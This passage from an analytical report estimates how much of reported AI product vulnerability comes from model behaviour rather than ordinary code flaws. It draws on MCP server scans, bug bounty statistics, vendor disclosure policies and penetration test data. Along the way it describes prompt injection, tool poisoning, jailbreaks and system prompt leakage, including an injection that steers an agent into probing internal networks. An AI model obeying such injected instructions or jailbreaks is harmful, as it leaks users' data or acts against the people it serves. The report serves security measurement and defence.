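A better count of open servers would give a result in between. In one of Padilla's measurement runs, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. If the same proportion of the 414 tested servers were open, the first row would be about 95 and the model-specific share about 19%.

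The two model-related rows are also uncertain, because Corvus tests the server without an AI client that might obey the attacker. One sign of prompt injection is that a tool returns the attacker's text in its output, but this does not show that a model would follow the text. Padilla also excluded attacks in which a malicious document misleads the client's model. One test for tool poisoning checks whether the server's tools change during a session without a notification, which could happen because of an attack or because a developer installed an update.

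Padilla manually reviewed the findings to which Corvus gave a confidence score of at least 70 out of 100, and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers. This stage probably favours conventional flaws, which are often easier to demonstrate. In one case of server-side request forgery, a request for an internal cloud address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an ordinary request. Suspicious wording alone scores at most 39, so a poisoned description would need other evidence to reach review.

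The prevalence of tool poisoning was 0% in Kraishan's study, 5.5% in Hasan's and 11.4% in Padilla's. Differences in the servers may explain some of the variation, but the three scanners also checked for different things.

A more basic problem with using tool poisoning to estimate the model-specific share is that a poisoned description is an attack someone has already planted, whereas a missing login check is a vulnerability an attacker might use later. The vulnerability that poisoning exploits is the model's tendency to obey what it reads, which is in the client rather than the server. Every model that connects to a server in the registry could therefore be vulnerable even if none of the servers is poisoned.

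A clean result can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with several published versions had moved a remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so nobody can use it to check whether those changed too.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) includes a model in the test. Its tool finds a suspicious path in a server's code, then revises a prompt until the attacker's input reaches the dangerous operation. These flaws are mostly ordinary coding errors that an attacker reaches through a model, so the results are useful for counting mixed chains. The tool raised no false alarms on a set of servers with no known flaws of this kind, but it missed some servers in a second set with known flaws because it doesn't yet cover SQL injection or code injection.

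## Bug bounty platform statistics

Bug bounty programmes cover products that the studies above couldn't test, such as hosted assistants with real customer accounts. They also record many flaws that never get a CVE. HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for other organisations, counted about 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025 (*Hacker-Powered Security Report*, 2025). For AI, the platforms mostly publish growth rates rather than a breakdown of reports by cause, which would be some of the best evidence on model-specific flaws.

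### From a report to a statistic

Suppose a researcher finds the flaw that lets users of the retailer's assistant read a stranger's chat. The report goes through five steps before it becomes part of a published figure:

1. The researcher checks that the assistant is in the programme's scope, then submits a report that names the affected asset and suggests a type of weakness.
2. In triage, staff at the platform or the retailer reproduce the flaw and check that nobody has already reported it.
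3. The retailer accepts the report as valid or rejects it, and usually pays for a valid one.
4. Someone settles the category. This flaw would probably be an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), the usual name for a missing ownership check on a numbered record.
5. The platform removes the names and adds the report to its totals.

HackerOne's totals include only valid reports, so they depend partly on what each company counts as a vulnerability. The totals also omit prompt injection flaws whose reports were wrongly closed as duplicates, a problem Thacker complained about.

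Changes in how reports are labeled can also produce apparent trends. Reports of "improper authorization" fell by 9% in 2025, while reports of insecure direct object references (IDOR) rose by 29%. HackerOne attributes the fall to researchers and triage teams classifying these flaws more precisely, and doesn't think companies have solved the problem.

A table in HackerOne's 2025 report lists 13 categories of conventional flaws, including cross-site scripting (13,197 valid reports), improper access control (8,787) and IDOR (6,016). Together they account for 52,527 reports, or 62% of the total. These counts cover every kind of product on the platform, and the table doesn't show how many of the flaws were in AI products. For AI reports, HackerOne gives percentage increases but not the underlying counts.

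"AI report" here means a report about an AI product, whoever wrote it. In HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, Jewel Timpe, the company's director of triage, distinguishes these from AI-generated reports. HackerOne counts reports from autonomous testing tools, or "hackbots", separately. Williams writes in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that hackbots submitted more than 1,100 reports, that about half were valid, and that 78% of the valid ones were cross-site scripting.

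### What the 2025 growth rates imply

HackerOne reports its main AI figures as changes from 2024 to 2025, where "2025" means the 12 months to June 2025. Because the figures share a base year, we can divide one by another. A 210% increase means the new number is 3.1 times the old one.

| Quantity | Increase | Multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid AI reports | 210% | 3.1 |
| Valid prompt injection reports | 540% | 6.4 |
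| Programmes with AI | 270% | 3.7 |
| Rewards for valid AI reports | 339% | 4.4 |

AI reports per programme fell by about 16% (3.1/3.7 = 0.84). Prompt injection's share of AI reports roughly doubled (6.4/3.1 = 2.06), and prompt injection reports per programme rose by 73% (6.4/3.7 = 1.73).

These figures don't give the share itself. Prompt injection's share of AI reports could have risen from 1% in 2024 to 2% in 2025, or from 40% to 83%. The only limit is that the 2024 share can't have been above 48%, because the 2025 share would then exceed 100%.

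The fall in reports per programme is also less informative than it looks, because a programme that added a chatbot in June 2025 counts as much as one that offered a chatbot all year. HackerOne counted 1,121 programmes with AI in 2025, which implies about 303 the year before. If those 303 had AI throughout both years and the other 818 added it at an even rate during 2025, the 818 would have had AI for half the year on average. The 2025 total would then be equivalent to 712 full-year programmes, 2.35 times the 2024 number, and reports per full-year programme would have risen by 32%.

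HackerOne also defines a programme "with AI" inconsistently. In its press release, HackerOne (2025) describes the 1,121 as programmes that included AI in scope. The full report counts programmes with AI in scope *or* with a valid AI report, and Williams gives the same definition. Under this broader definition, a programme without AI in scope is counted once it accepts a valid AI report, so some reports increase both the numerator and the denominator.

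### Ordinary bugs in the AI count

HackerOne's AI figures include some conventional vulnerabilities. Its 2025 report attributes 65% of the increase in AI reports to AI security issues "such as prompt injection, model manipulation, or exposed endpoints". An exposed endpoint is a server address that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach, and an attacker can often use it even when the model is working as intended.

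The figures for 2024 are more useful because they include shares. TechRepublic's *HackerOne*, a news article about that year's report, lists the most commonly reported vulnerabilities in AI assets. "AI safety" issues, such as getting a model to produce harmful content, were 55%, business logic errors were 30% and prompt injection was 11%. A business logic error is a flaw in the rules of a process, such as a shop that lets customers claim the same refund twice. If the categories don't overlap, removing the safety reports changes the picture completely:

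| Category | Share of all AI reports | Share without safety reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 55% | excluded |
| Business logic errors | 30% | 67% |
| Prompt injection | 11% | 24% |
| Everything else | 4% | 9% |

At least 66% of the 2024 reports were about model behaviour if jailbreaks and harmful output count as vulnerabilities. Many companies don't count them, and without them two thirds of the reports were business logic errors, which sounds like strong support for the claim that ordinary bugs dominate.

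Even the 67% may include attacks that need a model. If a customer talks the retailer's assistant into approving a refund, a triage team could reasonably label the result a business logic error because the customer bypassed the refund rules. The label would identify only the rule that failed, even if the model caused the failure.

The AI count probably misses other ordinary bugs. According to *AI Bug Bounty*, HackerOne's guide for companies, customers can register a chatbot or a model's web address as a separate type of asset called an "AI Model". If the retailer has done this, the flaw involving a stranger's chat might count as an AI report, but if the researcher files it against the retailer's website, it might count only toward the IDOR total. The 2025 report's methodology doesn't specify whether HackerOne identifies AI reports by asset or by type of weakness. A table of AI reports by asset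 and weakness would settle this, and HackerOne presumably has the data to produce one.

### Three annual reports compared

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024) distinguishes AI safety from AI security, which it defines as preventing attackers from abusing an AI system to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the systems around it. Safety reports earned $401 on average, compared with $689 in AI security programmes. Only a limited number of programmes accepted safety reports, but they accounted for more than half of all AI reports. The mix of AI reports across the platform in 2024 therefore depended heavily on what a few companies had asked for.

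The mix seems to have shifted towards security in 2025, but HackerOne's wording makes the size of the shift uncertain. HackerOne says that 35% of the *increase* in AI reports was about safety. If there were 100 reports in 2024, 55 of them about safety, the 2025 total would be 310, with about 129 (41%) about safety. If HackerOne meant 35% of all 2025 reports, the number about safety would be about 109. In either case, safety reports roughly doubled, while security reports grew to at least four times their 2024 number. The comparison is loose because the 55% refers to submitted reports and the 2025 figures refer to valid ones.

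With the same caution, the 11% for prompt injection in 2024 can serve as the missing base. Multiplying it by 2.06 gives about 23% for 2025. This is the best available estimate of prompt injection's share of AI reports on HackerOne, but it assumes the two reports used the same definitions.

HackerOne (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, gives reason to doubt the 2025 report's claim that valid AI reports grew by 210% in a year. It puts growth over that year and the next at 222%. If both figures are right, valid AI reports grew by only about 4% in the second year (3.22/3.10 = 1.04), while valid reports of all kinds grew by almost 9%, to 92,194.

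The programme numbers conflict more clearly. The chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in an interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), that programmes with AI assets in scope doubled over the two years. According to the 2025 report, they multiplied by 3.7 in one year. If both figures used the same measure, 46% of the programmes would have had to drop AI in the second year, which is hard to believe. Sprague was more likely using a narrower definition that excludes programmes with an AI report but no AI in scope.

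Changing the definition reverses the result. AI reports per programme fell by 16% in a year according to the 2025 figures, but rose by 61% in two years according to Sprague's (3.22/2 = 1.61). Neither figure is strong evidence on whether AI products are getting safer.

The categories also changed. The fastest-growing categories that HackerOne highlights for 2026 are system prompt leakage, up 557%, and misinformation, up 455%. (A system prompt is the developer's hidden instructions to the model.) Both are on the newer list in HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, but neither was on the older OWASP list that the 2025 report used. Unless HackerOne relabelled the 2024 reports, some of the growth reflects people starting to use a new label. Improper output handling grew by 264%.

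### huntr

Protect AI, a security company, bought the bounty site huntr and relaunched it in 2023 for open-source AI software only. Huntr's scope is almost the opposite of that of a bounty programme for a finished chatbot, and its rules are unusually explicit.

Huntr keeps a report private at first and invites the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, to confirm or reject the flaw. If nobody answers, Huntr's staff decide within 45 days. A valid report earns the researcher a bounty and, where applicable, a CVE, and whoever fixes the flaw can also earn a bounty. The report normally becomes public 90 days after submission. Under its *Participation Guidelines*, Huntr will generally respect a maintainer's wish not to issue a CVE, unless the flaw seriously endangers many users.

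The site accepts only flaws in code, which the researcher must demonstrate on a copy of the software they run themselves. It typically rejects flaws in live systems such as websites. If a finished assistant obeys instructions hidden in a customer's letter, the data won't include that flaw, however common it may be, unless the researcher can trace it to an error in an eligible project. But the rules also exclude many conventional weaknesses. Leaked keys are out of scope, and so are outdated dependencies unless an attacker can exploit them within the project. Barr blamed both, among other weaknesses, for leaks at AI companies.

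Huntr normally marks a report as informational if it involves a local library loading pickle files, a Python format that can carry code, but makes an exception if remote users can upload the file to a server. Under a separate trial programme, it pays for flaws in model files themselves, up to $1,500 for pickle and up to $3,000 for other formats, according to Huntr's *New top bounty*. Huntr couldn't promise CVEs or a publication date under that programme, so researchers could be paid for flaws that never appear in a public count.

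*Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) collected 6,427 huntr reports, including older ones about software unrelated to AI. In the AI projects, the most common vulnerability labels were path traversal (11.3%), improper access control (7.6%), denial of service (5.9%), operating-system command injection (5.5%) and stored cross-site scripting (4.2%).

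These are all conventional labels, and together they cover 34.5% of the AI vulnerabilities. The true conventional share could be lower, because a prompt injection can be filed under a label such as command injection, as happened in GitHub's advisories. The sample includes at most the 100 most recent reports from each project, so it underrepresents the projects with the most reports.

Ayala and Garcia note that their results don't match expert lists of machine-learning risks and suggest that the field needs a new taxonomy. A simpler explanation for the mismatch is that expert lists include attacks on a model's training data or behaviour, while huntr, under its rules, pays for errors in code.

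This affects the hand-labelled studies too. Wang and colleagues took most of their flaws from huntr, so the low share they found for unchecked model output partly reflects what huntr accepts.

### Zero Day Initiative, YesWeHack and Bugcrowd

The Zero Day Initiative, TrendAI's bug bounty programme, provides a much smaller sample. Girnus and colleagues report 35 AI-related cases, of which 15 (43%) affected Nvidia and eight (23%) affected the Chinese company Tencent. They report that two Tencent products, HunyuanVideo and HunyuanDiT, had deserialization flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. These are AI-component flaws, like the one in the Transformers library.

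A count by vendor can't show how many of the 35 needed a model. The programme's choice of targets probably matters too, since the AI category at its Pwn2Own contest included Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which runs models for other programs.

Eight of the 35 cases (23%) were critical, compared with 11.1% of the AI-related CVEs that had severity scores. Girnus and colleagues take this as a sign that offensive research finds flaws that are more dangerous. They may be right, but with only 35 cases the underlying rate could plausibly be from 12% to 39%. The sample may also skew toward severe flaws, because researchers have little reason to spend weeks on a flaw that will earn them almost nothing.

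YesWeHack has run dozens of AI programmes and sorts findings into classic vulnerabilities, AI-specific ones and problems of model behaviour, but it gives examples rather than counts for each group. In one critical example, an indirect prompt injection made an agent call a tool that sent requests to addresses the attacker chose, which let the attacker explore the internal network. This chain combines model-specific and conventional flaws, but YesWeHack lists it as AI-specific. The same list includes a leak of previous users' conversations through poor separation of sessions, which is usually a conventional flaw. Even if YesWeHack published counts, the findings would therefore still need sorting by cause.

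Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, has a new scheme for reporting AI vulnerabilities. In ITPro's *Inside Bugcrowd's plans to “demystify” AI security with new vulnerability reporting scheme*, Bugcrowd founder Ellis argues that many people looking at a system will find its flaws if they have "the right incentives and frameworks". The scheme could help measure the model-specific share if Bugcrowd publishes counts by category.

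### How pay and difficulty steer researchers

The 2024 safety reports paid about 40% less than the security reports, but there were more of them. HackerOne explains that safety reports have a lower barrier to entry. A person can look for harmful output by typing into a chat window, without knowing how web requests or access controls work. Ilana Arbisser, who worked on AI safety at Snap, says in HackerOne's report that many of the researchers testing Snap's systems knew little about AI but got past the safety filters through creativity and persistence.

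Researchers may prefer lower-paying reports if the work is quicker. Suppose a researcher needs one hour to find a $401 safety issue and four hours to find a $689 security flaw. The safety work pays $401 an hour and the security work about $172, so a researcher who wants the most money for their time will submit safety reports, even if the product has just as many security flaws.

How a company pays also changes what counts as one finding. For safety issues, HackerOne recommends "flags", which are fixed payments for reaching a stated result, because people can trigger the same problem in many ways. For example, getting an image generator to show blood might earn $250. For security flaws in AI products, it recommends paying at least $200 for a low-severity report and $5,000 for a critical one, rising to $500 and $10,000 if the product is already well tested.

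How a company rates each finding can greatly affect what people look for. In HackerOne's example table, an assistant that reveals hidden system prompts is a high-severity finding with a $5,000 bounty, but a leak of the model's original prompt is a low-severity finding with a $500 bounty if the information isn't sensitive. A company that applies the higher rating generously can expect many more people to look for system prompts. System prompt leakage is the fastest-growing category that HackerOne reported for 2026.

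Total rewards for AI reports grew 4.39-fold in 2025 while the number of valid reports grew 3.1-fold, so the average reward per valid report rose by about 42%. The shift from safety to security reports would explain an increase of only 7% to 11% at 2024 reward levels. The rest must come from higher rates, more serious findings or a larger share of reports earning a reward.

In HackerOne's surveys, the proportion of researchers who test AI systems also rose, from 9% to 19% in a year. AI reports tripled, but if the total number of active researchers stayed about the same, reports per AI-focused researcher rose by only about half. 96% of researchers still looked at web applications, so far more people were searching for conventional flaws than for model-specific ones.

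HackerOne also tried to measure the effect of pay directly. It examined 68 cases from 2018 to 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%, and compared the number of valid reports in the 12 weeks before and after each cut. Reports fell in 73% of the programmes, and the average decline was 22%.

The result for critical flaws is less clear. The report's text says critical reports "dropped by half", but its graphic and Williams both say that critical reports declined in half of the programmes, which is about what chance would produce. The analysis also has no comparison group of programmes that did not change their bounties. Reports might have fallen anyway as researchers ran out of easier flaws to find.

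Still, pay probably has some effect, and platforms are now encouraging companies to change what they pay for. HackerOne's 2025 report advises them not to overpay for common flaws such as cross-site scripting. Sprague tells Zorz that routine flaws will earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. Researchers are adopting such tools quickly. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that in a bounty programme for WordPress software, the share of submissions with some AI assistance rose from 16% to about 66% in under six months. If companies pay less for cross-site scripting and more for prompt injection, the model-specific share of bounty reports could rise even if the flaws in their products stay the same.

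## What vendors accept as a vulnerability

A company that runs a bug bounty decides what counts as a vulnerability before anyone submits a report. Its published scope lists the products people may test and the kinds of flaw it accepts or excludes. Staff normally reject reports about excluded flaws, and many researchers don't look for flaws that can't earn them anything, so excluded flaws are seldom counted.

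Suppose three people report problems with the retailer's assistant. The first read a stranger's chat by changing a number, the second got a false refund by putting white text in a letter, and the third made the assistant write abusive verse. If the retailer accepts only errors in its own code, it might record one vulnerability, a conventional one. If it accepts anything that loses money or exposes private information, whether its own or its customers', it would record two. If it also accepts bad output, it would record three.

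### The policies of 264 AI vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined how AI companies set these rules. A later version, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The researchers took 264 companies from product lists that the market research company Gartner maintains for nine AI categories. They then looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through search engines and on its website.

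Of the 264 companies studied, 168 had a policy on reporting flaws. The other 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, not even a security email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, although 48% of those that supply models did.

From those 48 policies the researchers extracted 422 passages and coded each by subject, such as an excluded type of flaw or a reason for excluding it. Two of them independently coded a random sample of 100 passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, and one then coded the rest. The policies named a type of AI vulnerability 140 times in all. The main types were:

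| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a conventional security goal, such as control of access to data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
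| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 90% for the first row and 17% for hallucinations, but one acceptance out of seven is 14%.

Each percentage is a share of the policies that name that type of flaw, not of all 264 vendors or the 48 that mention AI. The 71% for prompt injection means that ten of 14 policies accept it. About 34 of the AI policies don't name prompt injection, and neither do the other 216 vendors. Vendors that expressly accept prompt injection make up about 4% of the whole sample, and those that expressly exclude jailbreaks make up about 3%.

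Piao and colleagues put a flaw in the group with the 91% rate if the policy described it by its result, such as access to another customer's data, without naming an attack. A prompt injection that exposed another customer's data could therefore qualify under the first row as well as the fourth, so the 91% is not a rate for conventional flaws alone. The table is better evidence that vendors accept flaws that cause familiar kinds of harm than that they prefer flaws with conventional causes.

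Vendors whose policies don't mention AI vulnerabilities may still accept reports of them. The policy of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, didn't mention them, yet the company had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Another 49 vendors whose policies didn't mention them used bounty platforms, and HackerOne and Bugcrowd both let researchers choose an OWASP LLM category when they submit a report. Only seven vendors refused all AI reports, and one of them, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary.

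The study classes 46 vendors as proactive about AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. The restrictive group combines the seven refusals with the 96 companies that have no reporting channel. These sizes are approximate, because the 46 and the seven add up to 53 vendors with a stated position on AI, but only 48 have policies that mention it.

Vendors also change what they accept from year to year. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes to vendors' policies between 2018 and August 2025, and more than 57% of them altered which products or flaws were eligible. Some of the growth in reported prompt injections may therefore come from vendors starting to accept them.

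### Policies compared with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI that relies heavily on press reports. From 1,130 incidents they selected 320 that involved vendors whose policies mention AI. Discrimination and toxic content (26%) and misinformation (15%) together made up 41% of these incidents. Only 5% of all the vendors accepted reports about such content. Security attacks and models' lack of capability or robustness accounted for 29% of the incidents, and privacy breaches for 11%.

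The researchers also classified 260 papers on AI security and safety from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. More than half were about adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), poisoning or model extraction. Academics and vendors thus concentrated on similar technical problems, but vendors often took them up later. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to say they accepted reports of such attacks.

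These incidents don't measure how often each flaw occurs, because journalists can see a chatbot's racist answer but may never learn of a data leak that a company quietly repaired. Many of the incidents also involved no attacker, such as when a chatbot gave a false answer to an honest question.

### Jailbreaks, leaks and actions at four companies

Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to the scale it uses to rate reported flaws. In a November 2024 version of the scale, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without the victim clicking anything. If the victim has to click, the rating is important, one level lower. By this scale, the no-click version of EchoLeak is critical and the version with a click is important. If the attacker only influences what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue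 and assesses it separately. Most jailbreaks would presumably fall into this category.

Google opened a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two prompt injections among Google's own examples of qualifying flaws. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. Google most likely pays for a prompt injection only when it has a harmful effect like these. According to Particle News, base rewards for flaws in Google's flagship products reach $20,000 for harmful actions and $15,000 for theft of sensitive data.

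OpenAI divides reports between two public programmes. Its security programme takes reports of users getting access beyond their permissions. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a safety programme for risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. Staff can move reports between the programmes, so an analyst who counted only the security reports could miss an injection that Microsoft would rate critical.

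Anthropic's public policy of May 2026 limits its main programme to flaws in infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address for reporting them. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so staff could treat a leak caused by it as either a flaw in the code or a problem with the model's responses. The policy is clearer about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which normally asks the user before it runs a command. The company accepts reports of ways to bypass that request, but in May it was already working on a general fix and warned that it would probably close many of these reports as duplicates.

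| Company | Jailbreak | Injection that leaks data | Injection that triggers an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Content-related issue if it only changes output | Critical or important | Critical or important if the action is privileged |
| Google | Excluded | Accepted, up to $15,000 before bonuses | Accepted, up to $20,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI | Excluded, apart from private campaigns | Accepted as a safety issue if reliable | Accepted as a safety issue if harmful and reliable |
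| Anthropic | Excluded, with separate channels | Not named | Not named, but bypassing command permission is accepted |

The companies' treatment of system prompts shows how much a vulnerability count depends on their rules. Microsoft's table puts extracting a system prompt out of scope, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts. Neither company would count system prompt leakage, the fastest-growing category that HackerOne highlighted for 2026, as a vulnerability.

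Scope rules also exclude conventional flaws. Anthropic's policy excludes denial of service, dependency hijacking, most missing best practices and several kinds of account takeover. A jailbreak exclusion alone therefore doesn't show that a company's count leans towards conventional flaws, because that would also require figures for everything else the company turns away.

### Separate programmes for jailbreaks

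OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as ChatGPT Agent giving out dangerous biological information. Anthropic has run invitation-only programmes that paid up to $15,000, and later up to $25,000, for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across many topics. It has since opened a programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that could make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks.

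For that last kind, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. An assessor scores how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack and how easily attackers could discover it. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

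A scale like this measures what an attacker gains from the model, not how badly the product is broken, so its scores can't be added to CVSS scores. OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise a public count of jailbreaks in their announcements. Reports submitted through HackerOne might count toward that platform's totals, but most of this work doesn't appear in vulnerability statistics.

Outside organizations sometimes record flaws that vendors don't accept as vulnerabilities. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published a note on two jailbreak techniques. In one, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario inside another. This technique affected products from eight companies, including all four above. An analyst could count it as one flaw because the technique is the same, as eight because the products differ, or as none because the companies don't accept jailbreaks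 as vulnerabilities.

### Should model behaviour be excluded?

Vendors give several reasons for rejecting these reports. In the study by Piao and colleagues, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Five vendors, including Meta, objected that people can't reliably reproduce the behaviour, which makes it hard to verify a report or test a fix.

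OpenAI has argued that problems with a model "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". The retailer's developers can fix a missing ownership check by adding it. But if they retrain the assistant to refuse one request for abusive verse, a customer may get the same verse by rephrasing the request. Paying a bounty for each rephrasing would be expensive and fix very little. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a related distinction between security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, and abuse risks, which often belong to a feature that Google wants to keep, so it adds protections against large-scale misuse instead.

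Eight vendors in the study, including OpenAI, Dropbox and GitHub, directed reports of AI problems to a different channel (a form, an email address or the developers) and offered no reward. This can be sensible, since the people who train a model may not be the people who fix a web server.

Piao and colleagues reply that vendors who argue this way are shipping products they admit they can't fix, at least not directly. They recommend that vendors set up dedicated reporting for safety problems, monitor the trends and share data with outside researchers, but they don't ask vendors to pay for every offensive answer. If a company neither accepts reports of safety problems nor publishes what its other channels receive, outsiders can't tell a rare problem from a common one.

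Many applications use another company's model, so each company may leave a vulnerability for the other to handle. A researcher also may not know who supplies the model. Piao and colleagues suggest that application vendors either forward reports to the model's supplier or name the supplier and its policy.

Jailbreaks can have large consequences even when a bounty programme excludes them. In June, the US think tank CNAS (2026) described a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The model was unavailable during the dispute, but Anthropic has since released it again. CNAS regards jailbreaks as fundamental to machine learning and wants the government to have a predictable process for judging the risk each one poses.

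Reproducibility is the weakest of the vendors' reasons. A company can accept unpredictable attacks as vulnerabilities by setting a minimum success rate, as OpenAI does, although its minimum of 50% is high. An injection that works in one email out of ten would not qualify, but an attacker who sent 1,000 such emails could expect about 100 successes.

If a flaw is hard to fix, a vendor has good reason not to pay for every example of it. But the difficulty doesn't justify leaving the flaw out of a count, and the CVE rules don't require a fix.

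The argument from impact is much stronger when a jailbreak affects only the person who typed it than when an attacker tricks Thacker's AI log analyst into ignoring an intrusion. The attacker's text doesn't make the analyst leak anything or take any action, so the attack fits poorly into rules that require a leak or an action. OpenAI will consider unlisted flaws case by case, but only if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Both requirements favour mixed chains, in which the developers have an ordinary flaw to repair, over attacks that need only a model failure. The log analyst's error is therefore among the flaws a bounty count is most likely to miss.

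### Higher rewards for AI flaws

Rewards can have the opposite effect on the count. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for others of equal severity, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws, and four paid less. The top reward for an AI flaw never exceeded the top reward for a conventional one.

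Large payments also tend to go to injections with serious results. Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft's highest AI bounties are for critical prompt injections that need no action from the victim. OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500 for severe and consistently reproducible problems, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Researchers who can build a complete attack therefore have reason to look for one at these companies, but only making a chatbot say something offensive may earn nothing.

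Higher pay for flaws in AI products doesn't always mean higher pay for model failures. Piao and colleagues explain that the companies that pay more often classify their AI products as core assets. If the higher rate applies to the whole product, a researcher could also earn it for a conventional flaw, such as a missing access check on the chatbot's server.

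## Findings from commercial penetration tests

Penetration testers charge for their time rather than earning a bounty for each accepted report, so their findings can include flaws that bounty programs don't cover and that have no CVE. Customers rarely publish the results, so most public figures are percentages released by the firms that sell the tests, based on findings pooled from many customers.

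### How a test shapes its findings

If the retailer wants its assistant tested, it first agrees with the testing firm on a scope, meaning the addresses, accounts and kinds of attack the testers may use. Many firms sell testing of the model as a separate service. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* is meant to fill gaps that a traditional penetration test might leave. NetSPI offers monthly testing of how well an LLM resists manipulation, and a separate review of a model's training data and algorithms.

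In the invented example from the start, the assistant had six conventional flaws, one AI-component flaw and three model-specific ones. A web application test might find four of the conventional flaws and nothing else. An LLM test of the same product might find one conventional flaw and all three model-specific ones. The conventional share would be 100% in the first test and 25% in the second.

The testers' methods also affect which vulnerabilities they find. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that test cases work badly on AI if they were written for software that always responds to the same input in the same way. A tester can usually exploit a missing ownership check on every attempt. But if a prompt injection works on 5% of independent attempts, a tester who makes ten has only a 40% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who makes 100 is almost certain to. A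 short test will therefore miss more model-specific flaws than conventional ones.

Automated tools can raise the conventional share of reported vulnerabilities. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* quotes a respondent who found AI testing tools fine for SQL injection but poor at checking business rules, such as a limit of one coupon use per customer. According to the description of *SEC536*, a SANS training course on testing AI systems, some testers have an AI agent read a customer's source code and commonly find five critical flaws on the first day, in systems that a skilled person had tested a year earlier. The flaws are familiar kinds, such as authentication bypasses. A firm that adopted this method would probably report a higher conventional share.

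Finally, someone writes up the results. They decide whether one mistake on 20 pages counts as one finding or 20, and give each finding a category and a severity. Firms do this differently. BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report 2026* (2026) covers 531,770 findings from 4,970 tests of all kinds, or about 107 per test. CyberCX (2026) reports more than 70,000 findings from over 7,500 engagements, or about nine each. Over half of BreachLock's findings are cryptographic failures such as expired certificates, which quickly become numerous on a large network.

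### SQL injection in Cobalt's 2024 tests

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, has published one of the few breakdowns with both conventional and LLM labels. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) lists the most common findings in its 2024 tests of AI and LLM applications:

| Finding | Kind of label | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Conventional | 19.4% |
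| Insecure output handling | LLM | 14.5% |
| Prompt injection | LLM | 11.5% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | Conventional | 9.7% |
| Model denial of service | LLM | 5.5% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM | 4.2% |
| Overreliance | LLM | 2.4% |
| Not listed | Unknown | 32.8% |

SQL injection was the most common finding, but conventional flaws may not be the majority. The two listed conventional types make up 29.1% of findings, and the five listed LLM types make up 38.1%. The remaining third is unlisted, so the conventional share could be anywhere from 29% to 62%.

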